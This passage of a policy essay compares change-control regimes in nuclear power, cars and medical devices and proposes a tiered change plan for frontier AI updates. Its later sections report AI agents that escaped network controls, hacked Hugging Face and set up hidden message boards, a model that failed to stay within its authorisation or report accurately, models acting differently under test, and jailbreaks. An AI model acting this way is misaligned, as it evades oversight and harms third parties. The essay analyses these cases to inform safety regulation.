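- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either (four criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material; or
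- depart from a method of analysis described in the safety report.

The last criterion prevents an operator from making a change look harmless by switching to a more favourable calculation. In 1997, NRC staff took the view that an operator should use the same method to analyse the plant before and after a change, because results from different methods are not comparable.

The rule does not define "minimal". For consequences, NRC staff proposed a maximum of 10% of the gap between the value already calculated and the regulatory limit, with a lower ceiling for some accidents. An NRC advisory committee objected that the agency had not justified this figure or explained how it would manage a series of changes.

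Suppose an accident would expose people to 5 units of radiation and the limit is 25. A first change could add 2 units, 10% of the 20-unit gap between the dose and the limit. A second could add 1.8, 10% of the remaining 18, and after ten such changes the dose would be about 18. That is still under the limit, but the changes would have used up almost two-thirds of the original safety margin. The baseline moves because section 50.59 compares each change with the safety report as updated, including the effects of earlier changes made without NRC approval.

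Operators screen changes first, so most are never evaluated against the eight criteria. According to NRC (2021), a manual for inspectors, a change needs a full evaluation if it has any adverse effect, however small, on a function described in the safety report, regardless of the change's benefits. The effect may be indirect. For example, the safety report may describe how a pump must perform without mentioning its bearings, so an operator replacing the bearings would miss the connection by relying on a word search.

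Operators conduct about 475 screenings but only five full evaluations per reactor per year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014). They must keep a written justification for each evaluated change they make without an amendment and send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every 24 months.

### San Onofre

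In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in its two reactors at San Onofre. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. Edison sought licence amendments for some related technical specifications but decided that the replacement itself did not need one. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them since 1989 under section 50.59, which allows some changes without an amendment, and only six had replaced them after getting one.

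On 31 January 2012, one of the new generators leaked. More than 100 tubes had rubbed against each other because a design error had exposed them to harsher conditions than the engineers expected. The leak released very little radiation, but Edison closed both reactors permanently in June 2013.

Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) report in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* that inspectors found Edison had switched computer programs for part of its analysis without addressing whether the NRC had approved the new program for that purpose. The inspectors called this a minor violation because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have needed approval. They treated Edison's failure to verify the design as more serious.

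The inspector general was less satisfied, because at least 14 other methods of analysis had changed without appearing in Edison's screening. The inspector general also questioned how the NRC had cleared the new program. The rule requires approval for the "intended" application, but the NRC had relied on its approval of the program for "similar" applications at other plants.

NRC officials disagreed about whether Edison had classified the replacement correctly. The leader of the inspection team thought the replacement had needed no license amendment. The acting head of the reactor office could not tell, because the screening might have had gaps. A former deputy head of the regional office believed that Edison should have applied for one and that the NRC would have rejected the design.

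Dapas and colleagues reply that nobody had recognised the design error, so a better evaluation under section 50.59 would not have revealed it. They argue that the section determines who must approve a change, while separate rules require the company to check the design. The distinction is fair, although Dapas headed the regional office whose 2009 inspection the inspector general had criticised. A licence review would have brought in more engineers, who might have questioned the calculations, but they would have started from the same ones, so it is uncertain whether they would have found the error.

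### Software updates in cars

Regulators can also approve how a company makes its decisions. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156*, which took effect in January 2021, requires a carmaker to have a certified software update management system before it can get type approval for a vehicle that permits updates. According to *unece r156*, a page from the software vendor itemis, the regulation covers updates that a workshop installs by cable as well as those sent over the air.

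Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains that for each update the carmaker must record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and whether it affects any type-approval requirement. If a new version only changes the colours on the entertainment screen, the existing approval should still be valid. If it changes how the brakes respond, the carmaker has to judge whether it needs an extension of the approval.

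The regulation also provides for an identification number, the RXSWIN, for the software relevant to a particular approval. The carmaker must be able to show which software versions the number covers. An inspector can therefore link the software in a car to the version the authority approved, even if the model name has not changed.

A certificate shows that a carmaker has an adequate procedure, but the carmaker's staff may still misjudge a particular update. National authorities also have doubts about relying on one another's certificates. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, reports that several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition.

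In July 2026, the NRC proposed a similar approach for part of section 50.59. Under *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an operator could adopt new methods of analysis without separate approval if the NRC had approved the operator's programme for testing them. The NRC would require a programme tailored to each method because it considers reactors and methods too varied for a single generic one.

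The proposal would also let operators use risk calculations, such as of the annual probability of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment failure is no more than minimal. A calculated figure is easier to check than a word like "minimal", but it comes from the operator's own risk model, so the NRC would accept only models it had already found acceptable in an earlier application. The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final rule for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

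### Incentives on both sides

A company's engineers usually know more about a change than anyone else, but the company saves time and money if they classify it as minor. This can affect the classification even when the engineers are honest. A team that expects its update to work may see little reason to look for evidence that it won't.

Companies can also design a change to stay below the threshold. Fairewinds, in an analysis published by the campaign group Friends of the Earth, alleged that Edison had planned its replacement around section 50.59 to avoid a fuller review. NRC staff considered this acceptable in principle, because a change that meets none of the criteria should still be safe. Under guidance that the agency endorses, operators may redesign a change so that it no longer needs approval. This helps if the redesign makes the change safer, but it can also encourage companies to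 divide up or redescribe a change without reducing its risk.

If a regulator made every decision itself, it would need far more staff. According to the inspector general, American nuclear plants carry out about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. If each took an NRC engineer one day, the agency would need more than 220 full-time engineers for this work. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House budget proposal for 2027 would instead cut nearly 200 of the agency's full-time employees. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had been losing its most experienced people.

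A larger staff would still depend on the company for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing's documents about MCAS.

### Evidence on the remedies

Written criteria make it harder to call every change minor, but people can still apply them differently, as NRC officials did at San Onofre. The criteria can also be too strict. Before the NRC revised section 50.59 in 1999, operators applied for amendments for many changes that hardly affected the plant, and abandoned some beneficial changes to avoid the process.

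Guidance on the criteria can contain mistakes too. After the leak, NRC staff noticed a misleading sentence in industry guidance that the agency had endorsed more than a decade earlier, in 2000. Operators could read it as telling them to compare a revised method with its previous revision, but the rule required them to compare it with the method in the safety report. Edison had quoted the guidance in its evaluation, although the NRC did not think this caused the shortcomings.

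Records let investigators reconstruct a decision years later. Investigators used them to discover that Edison had not properly justified its change of computer program, but they could no longer answer some questions about the screening from the available information. A company that records only the changes it considers important leaves no evidence of the important ones it overlooked.

Sending records to a regulator helps only if someone reads them. The inspector general examined how two NRC branches had handled the latest 21 updates to plants' safety reports. Staff had reviewed five within the required 90 days and nine after more than a year. Only two of the reviews mentioned the operators' summaries of changes made without approval. Two project managers said the reviews had low priority.

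Inspectors can check a sample of decisions in more depth. Inspections take place every three years, and at the average rate San Onofre's two reactors would have produced about 2,850 screenings in that time. The 2009 inspection covered 35 items. If 1% of the decisions had been wrong and the inspectors had chosen at random, they would have had about a 30% chance of picking at least one wrong decision.

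NRC inspectors improve these odds by using judgement to select items. In 2009 they selected the steam generators but missed the weaknesses that specialists found later. The inspector responsible told investigators that with more experience he might have looked further. In this case, better training would have helped more than a larger sample. Dapas and colleagues planned more training, and wanted inspection procedures to identify major modifications that experts should examine before the plant restarts.

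The evidence on penalties is weaker. The FAA's settlements with Boeing and the criminal fine for Olympus show that regulators sometimes punish companies for related failures, but not how many wrong classifications the threat of punishment prevents. A fine can also be too small. Suppose an AI developer's own framework requires a four-week assessment before a major update, and each day of delay costs $1 million. Skipping the assessment would save $28 million, while New York's maximum penalty for a first violation will be $1 million. The developer would also risk its reputation and lawsuits, but the fine alone would be a poor deterrent. Penalties also can't deter an error nobody has recognised. Edison, which lost two reactors, already had a strong reason to get the design right.

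Internal reviewers need protection because they may have to delay their own employer's product, and there are signs of undue pressure on Boeing's ODA unit. Congress added protections in 2020, but it is hard to find evidence that they have changed decisions, because when a reviewer successfully resists pressure, there is no accident to investigate.

A duty to report disagreement would at least put objections on record. NRC employees can formally object to a document through a procedure called non-concurrence, and one employee used it against part of the San Onofre review. The agency resolved the objection to that person's satisfaction and published the resolution as an appendix. This shows that an organisation can handle a dispute openly, but one case is not enough to establish that such procedures lead to better decisions.

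### Auditors and evaluators for AI

Neither the independent evaluators under the EU Code nor Anthropic's outside reviewers have to check the decisions that exempt an update from a full assessment. Under the proposed American AI Security Act, the government would review a modified model only after someone had decided that the modification was substantial.

An auditor checking these decisions would need a complete list of updates, including changes to prompts, tools and filters that the developer considered minor. The auditor should also choose which updates to examine. A random sample would show how often the developer gets ordinary decisions wrong, while a targeted sample could focus on updates that affect many users or loosen a safeguard. An identification number like the one for cars would help the auditor confirm that the version being examined was the one people had used.

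An AI auditor can put the same questions to the old and new versions of a model in an afternoon, provided the developer has kept both, whereas a nuclear inspector can't run a new steam generator for a year before the operator installs it. The auditor could therefore test some "minor" updates instead of only reading the developer's reasons for calling them minor. As in nuclear analysis, both versions should be given the same test. If the developer replaces a benchmark along with the model, the comparison is much less reliable, so the auditor should also review changes to the tests.

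The 2009 inspection at San Onofre also shows that auditors need both access and the expertise to recognise a weak argument. There may be few people outside AI companies who have that expertise and no financial interest in the result.

An evaluator embedded in a company could see decisions before release and hear doubts that never reach a formal report. This would be especially useful when an update spends only days in testing. But an evaluator who works with the developers every day may come to share their assumptions, and may hesitate to object if the company can end the arrangement. To avoid being in the same position as Boeing's unit members, an embedded evaluator would need pay and tenure that the developer doesn't control, and a direct way to contact a regulator.

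An embedded evaluator could have asked OpenAI to respond in writing to its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update. The company might still have released the update, but an auditor could later have seen who objected and why OpenAI overruled them.

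## A change plan for a frontier model, worked through

Auditors can judge a developer's decision about an update more easily if the developer has stated in advance which updates it expects, how it will test them and which results it will accept. Device makers do this in predetermined change control plans. The illustrative plan below applies this approach to a frontier model. No developer uses it, and its limits are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. It also assumes an outside assessor who can refuse a change, which American law does not provide for.

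Suppose a company offers the public an assistant that answers questions, searches the web and writes code. A person reads each result before acting on it. The assessor has examined version 1.0 and approved the plan.

### The baseline and the tiers

The baseline must include everything that shaped the test results. For version 1.0, the company stores the weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards and default settings, along with the intended use and the score on every test. It gives the package one identification number, as carmakers do for approved software, so a new system prompt means a new number even if the weights stay the same. The company also keeps version 1.0 in working order so that it can run new tests on that version.

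*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that certificates name the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway they depend on. The plan then sorts changes into three tiers.

| Tier | Changes | Evidence before release | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tighter safeguards; a return to an approved version | Automated tests, which take a few hours | Two employees from different teams |
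| 2 | Further training on listed subjects; system prompt edits; listed tools that only read information | Every test in the plan, and a written critique by another team | The company's head of safety; the assessor has ten working days to object |
| 3 | Everything else, including looser safeguards, new uses and any change that misses a limit | A new assessment of the affected risks | The assessor |

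These tiers are adapted from the American reporting routes for changes to medicines. OpenAI already varies the depth of its testing. Its *updating our preparedness framework* describes automated evaluations that can keep pace with frequent updates, and expert-led "deep dives".

The company sets a separate limit for each property it tests, so a gain in one can't offset a loss in another. It calculates 95% confidence bounds and requires the unfavourable bound to stay within the limit.

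| Property | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 2,000 questions, of which version 1.0 answers 90% correctly | No more than 3 points below any approved version |
| Staying within the user's instructions | 1,000 tasks that contain an obstacle | No more than 3 points below any approved version |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 3,000 independent attempts | No failures |
| Refusing harmless requests by mistake | 2,000 requests, of which version 1.0 refuses 2% | A rise of no more than 2 points |
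| Hacking ability | Secret tasks, of which version 1.0 completes 40% | A rise of less than 5 points |

### Drift across successive margins

The accuracy limit refers to "any approved version" because a margin measured only from the latest version moves with each update. If each version may be 10 points worse than the one before, a model that starts at 90% can fall to 50% in four updates, each within the margin. If the company measures the same margin from version 1.0, no version may fall below 80%, however many updates there are.

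A version that was truly 10 points worse would usually fail a good test, because the whole confidence range has to lie within the margin. Smaller losses pass more easily, and they accumulate. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software, with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. Each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two, so both fell by 1.25 points every two updates. At that rate, both would be 12.5 points lower after 20 updates.

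When the simulated policy compared each version only with the last one approved, both measures ended well below where they started. Statisticians call this decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials.

A fixed baseline also has a weakness, because the company may lose all the improvements it has made since. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. A policy that compared them only with the original did worst, about as badly as one that approved everything. Feng and colleagues controlled the drift in the first simulation by requiring each version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and the illustrative plan uses the same rule.

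Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Feng and colleagues therefore set limits on bad approvals. One of their policies capped the expected number at 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Spread evenly, this leaves each version a little over a 1% chance of passing wrongly, so the tests have to be stricter. That is a disadvantage when most updates are good. In the second simulation, the simple comparison with the last version produced the best average performance, because its looser test let improvements through sooner.

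These results come from simulations in which the patients and data source stayed the same. A chatbot's users and their requests change over time, so the company would need to refresh its questions and run every approved version on the new set.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Even if a model never fails a test, its failure rate may not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

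(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With one failure, the company would need about 4,750 trials to support the same claim.

A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. If users make a million dangerous requests a month, it allows up to 1,000 harmful answers. The test is also hard to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and a model with a rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance.

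The calculation works only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect or predict the result of another. Suppose the testers write 30 dangerous scenarios and reword each one 100 times. If the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, they have in effect run 30 trials, not 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. Testers therefore need to draw separate requests at random from the kind of use they want to describe. They should also start each trial afresh, since agents that share a memory or can exchange messages may repeat one another's mistakes.

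The trials must also resemble real use. If engineers adjust the model until it passes a particular set of questions, those questions no longer represent the ones users will ask. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models do this and setting thresholds that would block further progress, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

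No number of random trials can bound a determined attacker's success rate, because an attacker keeps trying new requests until one works, then repeats it. The plan therefore also gives skilled testers a fixed amount of time to try to break the safeguards.

### Proving that an ability has not risen

For a dangerous ability such as hacking, the company instead has to show that the new version has not become much better. The plan assumes that hacking ability has risen by 5 points or more, and the company has to produce enough evidence to reject that assumption. A common statistical test starts by assuming no difference and looks for evidence of one. A careless developer could easily pass such a test, because a test that is too small rarely detects a difference.

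Suppose version 1.0 completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the new version completes 46. The difference is not statistically significant, so the company could truthfully report that it "found no significant increase". But the upper 95% bound on the increase is about 17 points, so the data are also compatible with a much more dangerous model.

With 100 tasks, the new version would have to score at least 7 points lower than the old one to meet the limit. If both versions scored exactly 40%, the company would need about 520 tasks to rule out a rise of 5 points. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks then matter less.

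A model may score below its ability because the testers gave it no suitable tool, too little time or a poor prompt, and adding more tasks does not fix this. A skilled user could later supply what was missing. The company should therefore make a serious effort to get the best performance from both versions, and the assessor should check how much effort it made.

### When the plan stops applying

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends specifying the model version, the deployment context and the capability thresholds beyond which a safety argument no longer holds. It also lists events that should prompt a reassessment, such as jumps in capability and new information about threats. The illustrative plan becomes void if:

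- the model exceeds a limit on a dangerous ability after release;
- someone finds an attack that reliably defeats a safeguard on which the assessor relied;
- many people begin to use the model in a way that the baseline did not cover;
- a test turns out to be faulty, or its secret questions leak; or
- 12 months have passed.

If the plan becomes void, the company may not release further changes under Tier 2 until the assessor has reviewed the plan. The company can still tighten safeguards or return to an approved version. It does not automatically have to withdraw the model, because a leaked test makes future results less trustworthy but does not necessarily endanger users.

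The company first releases each Tier 2 change to 1% of users. If this produces 300,000 conversations without a detected failure, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.001%, assuming the monitor catches every failure, or 0.002% if it catches only half. Monitoring can therefore reveal rarer problems than testing before release.

An alert also needs a deadline. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's rule for research on its more capable models. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The illustrative plan applies this rule to released updates.

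The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a technical control that could enforce such a pause. At OpenAI, a central service must authorize a research model before it produces an answer, and the company can stop a task within 35 seconds. If the service fails, OpenAI blocks all requests from its frontier research models. A public product would need a different default, because some people may depend on it. The company in the example would switch users back to the previous version, with its original prompt, tools and safeguards.

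### Three updates

| Update | What changes | Starting tier | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard patch | Filter | 1 | 1 |
| Further training for coding | Weights | 2 | 3, for hacking risk only |
| New tools for autonomous work | Tools and intended use | 3 | 3 |

Researchers tell the company about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past its safeguards. Engineers adjust the filter to block it. The patch only tightens a safeguard, so it starts in Tier 1. The new filter stops all 3,000 test requests that use the jailbreak. It also refuses 52 of 2,000 harmless requests, compared with 40 before. That is an increase of 0.6 percentage points, and the upper bound of about 1.4 is within the 2-point limit. The company releases the patch the same day.

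The jailbreak itself requires a separate decision. If it reliably defeated the old filter, the evidence for version 1.0 was weaker than the assessor thought, and the plan is void until the assessor has reviewed it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) likewise says that developers will probably have to adapt their safety arguments when people discover clever jailbreaks. Separating this decision from the repair lets the company protect users immediately without treating the repair as proof that nothing else was wrong.

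The company next trains the model on more code. The plan lists coding as a subject for further training, so the update starts in Tier 2. Accuracy on general questions falls from 90% to 89.2%, and the lower bound on the change is a loss of about 2.4 points, which is within the margin. But on 1,000 hacking tasks, the new version completes 46%, up from 40%. The increase is between about 2 and 10 points, so the company can't rule out a rise of 5 points and the update moves to Tier 3. The assessor examines the hacking risk and any new safeguards against it, but does not repeat assessments of other risks, such as biological ones, if the tests for those risks found no relevant increase.

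In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a similarly mixed update, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, but it did not reliably stay within its authorisation or tell users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had regressed in both areas compared with GPT-6 Astra. A single overall score might have hidden the problem, because greater persistence can help a model finish tasks and also lead it to ignore limits. If staying within instructions had its own margin, such a model could fail however well it did on everything else.

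In the last update, the company gives the model an email account, a web browser it can control and permission to work for hours without supervision. The weights are unchanged, but the update goes straight to Tier 3. The assessor approved version 1.0 assuming that a person would read each result before acting on it, and now the model acts by itself. As under the EU Code, old evidence about what the model knows may still be valid, but evidence about its refusals is less useful, because a harmful task may consist of many steps that each look harmless.

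The company could make the new assessment easier by seeking approval for narrower access. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies advise limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If the assistant could draft emails but not send them, a person would still decide whether to send each one. A tool that only reads the user's calendar would need only Tier 2 if the plan already listed it.

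If the assessor approves the autonomous version, it becomes a new baseline for autonomous work. The limits based on version 1.0 still apply to everything both versions do. Otherwise, each new assessment would reset the margins and the drift would return, though more slowly.

### Safety cases that change with the model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries in which failures can kill people. A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps up to date as the system and the evidence change. The illustrative plan could form part of a dynamic safety case. The safety case would explain why version 1.0 is acceptable, and the plan would specify which changes leave that explanation valid.

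*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts fine-tuning and applying safeguards as development, so its scope would cover both the coding update and the filter patch. But a promise to keep a safety case current is weak unless the developer states what would make a revision necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail about what would count as necessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes live certification, under which a material change would lead to the certificate being flagged or downgraded pending review, so users would know that the evidence was out of date.

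*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes safety cases for an earlier stage. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

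The guidelines contain several checks that a plan for released models could use. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing every affected run. The Tier 2 critique and the events that void the illustrative plan follow the same logic.

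The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment, so they would cover the coding update but not the filter patch or the new tools. Training also poses a different problem from release, because the weights change continually during a run and the developer has to argue that the run will be safe before it has a finished model to test. The developer must therefore rely more on isolating and monitoring the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this division and adds that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release.

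thezvi welcomed the guidelines but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was also uneasy about relying on enumeration. The illustrative plan has the same weakness, since it tests only for the problems on its list and could miss one like GPT-4o's flattery.

### Costs and objections

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. The company also reports that the new security requirements have imposed great cost and delays on its research. Both reports concern research on very capable models, so an ordinary chat product might cost less to monitor.

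Testing autonomous work also takes many hours. If each of 3,000 tasks lasts four hours, the model has to work for 12,000 hours. Many copies can work at once, but a person who spends ten minutes checking the record of each task would need 500 hours.

A longer list of tests catches more faults but also stops more good updates. If a plan has 40 independent limits and a good update has a 5% chance of missing each one, the update will miss at least one 87% of the time. The company can use larger tests to reduce these false alarms, but it should not repeat a failed test until the model passes.

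Developers may also find such a plan too restrictive. A company that updates its model every two weeks would spend almost all of that time waiting for the assessor's ten working days to end. It might combine several updates to save time, but engineers would then struggle to find which one caused a fault. New techniques not listed in the plan would go to Tier 3, and a developer whose important updates all went there would have little reason to write a plan.

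If the company describes the permitted changes more broadly, the plan may stop constraining it. "Further training to improve helpfulness" could cover almost any update, so only the limits would restrict what the company could release. The assessor could check the tests by secretly submitting a version that engineers had deliberately made worse, for example by training it to agree with users' mistakes. If that version passed, the assessor would know the plan was too weak before a real update exposed the gap.

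## Where the analogy fails

The illustrative change plan assumes that an assessor has approved version 1.0, that tests predict how the model will behave, and that the company can switch everyone back to an older version. These assumptions often don't hold for frontier models. Regulators could write different rules to handle open-ended use, the lack of a baseline, capability gains that come from users, harm before release, and the pace of updates. But the comparison itself starts to fail when a small change affects all of a model's behaviour, when a model can detect that it is being tested, or when its weights are already on other people's computers.

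### No limit on use

The FDA allows planned changes to a device only within its intended use. Fibresolve's intended use is to help doctors diagnose one lung disease, so the rule excludes almost everything else. If a developer describes its model as an assistant for questions and everyday tasks, the same rule would exclude very little. The developer could train the model in tax law, chemistry or computer security without going beyond that description. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices based on generative AI, which can often produce text on far more subjects than their labels mention.

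A general-purpose model can help with tasks that nobody thought of during testing. Doctors also prescribe medicines for conditions that regulators never considered, but a blood-pressure drug has a limited range of effects, and reviewers have already studied many of them.

A regulator could define the limits by hazard instead. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Under a hazard-based rule, a company could teach its model tax law without review, but it would have to resubmit the model after a large gain in hacking ability. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, includes a "deployment card" that would state the conditions under which a company may offer its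 model.

A list of hazards, like the illustrative plan, can miss a fault such as GPT-4o's flattery. If a product has one job, a reviewer can at least ask whether it still does that job well.

### No approved version to compare with

Most frontier models have no approved version, so a rule that each new version must be no worse than the approved one cannot be applied to them. Regulators also have not agreed on what "safe enough" would mean. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which fall into hazard categories, each with required safeguards.

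In June 2026, after the US government had restricted access to Fable and GPT-5.6, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that even officials did not know what a company had to do to get permission, and predicted that they would therefore refuse every request until they had a standard. The prediction was too strong, since the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 the next month. But officials published no standard when they did, and other developers learned little from the decision.

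Older regimes, like AI regulation, began without an approved baseline. In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid medicine after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. When Congress extended controls to devices in 1976, products already on sale became the first that 510(k) applicants could compare new devices with. The EU Code of Practice similarly accepts some models from before July 2025 as reference models.

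Regulators can therefore start from existing products, but they also need absolute limits, because a new version that is no worse than an unsafe one is still unsafe. Fibresolve, for example, had to meet targets for sensitivity and specificity in addition to its margin.

Security agencies may want to keep their tests secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that officials could still publish the thresholds that trigger a review. American export rules did this for encryption by stating key lengths in bits, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

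*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that agencies publish hazard levels, with safeguards for each, within six months. The agencies could probably name the levels in that time, but showing that particular safeguards are sufficient for each level would be harder. Even the long-established rule for changes to nuclear plants does not define "minimal".

### Capability that rises without an update

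Change control normally begins when a company changes its product, but users can make an unchanged model more capable. They can write software, called scaffolding, that splits a job into steps, calls the model for each step and gives it tools. *Certified Safe* mentions Devin, a product that uses scaffolding to turn language models into a software engineer.

Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks on its first attempt. A user then writes a program that gives the model three attempts at each task and detects when one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the success rate rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³), although the developer has changed nothing.

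People can also discover new ways around a model's safeguards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. The Commerce Department restricted both models within about a day, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Rasser adds that it is still unclear what the researchers found and whether anyone independent confirmed it.

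Regulators can respond by requiring reassessment of unchanged models, as the EU Code of Practice already does when new evidence or new uses appear. An approval could also expire after a fixed period, as in the illustrative plan, so that evaluators retest the old model with the latest tools. Developers would still have to find out what users had built. They can look for unusual activity on their own servers, but they can't see how someone uses a copy of the weights elsewhere.

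### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to learn what they could do.

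OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents, each working on its own task. Some agents that could not solve their tasks started looking for the answers on other companies' systems. They also shared discoveries through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's infrastructure.

The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team noticed such messages and saw that agents were accessing the internet, which was forbidden. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. Staff repaired the affected system and resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

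According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of what staff noticed in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

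A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered this one. However, regulators of physical products sometimes act before a product goes on sale. An American company generally needs the FDA's permission before it tries a high-risk experimental device on patients. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar system for AI. A company would need authorisation before a large training run and would estimate the model's capabilities at checkpoints during the run.

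Checkpoints might have helped in this case. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. But it used monitors it had improved after the incident, so a checkpoint in June might still have missed the trend. The rules would also have to cover test conditions, because the intrusion happened during an evaluation meant to help OpenAI choose safeguards.

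### Reviews that take longer than updates

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026 replaced a 22-day-old version. The FDA takes much longer than that to review a device.

| FDA review | Time to decision |
|---|---|
| 510(k), fiscal year 2023 | 127 days on average |
| 510(k), fiscal year 2024 | 139 days on average; the goal was 124 |
| Original PMA or panel-track supplement, fiscal year 2023 | 302 days on average; the goal was 290 |
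| Real-time supplement, fiscal year 2024 | Within 90 days of FDA time in 275 of 277 cases |

These figures come from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, with data to September 2025. If the 7 October version of GPT-6 Luna had needed a 139-day review, OpenAI would have had to wait until 23 February 2027 to release it. At one update every 22 days, the company would have had six newer versions ready by then. A PMA-style review of Claude Opus 4.6 that began on 10 February 2026 would have ended around 9 December, six months after Fable 5 became available to the public.

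The comparison exaggerates the problem in two ways. First, applicants cause part of the delay. FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), which counts slightly differently, reports that 510(k)s from fiscal year 2024 took an average of 143 days, of which companies used 69. Second, the 510(k) and PMA averages also cover new devices and large changes, while many smaller changes to devices and medicines need only a notice or a record.

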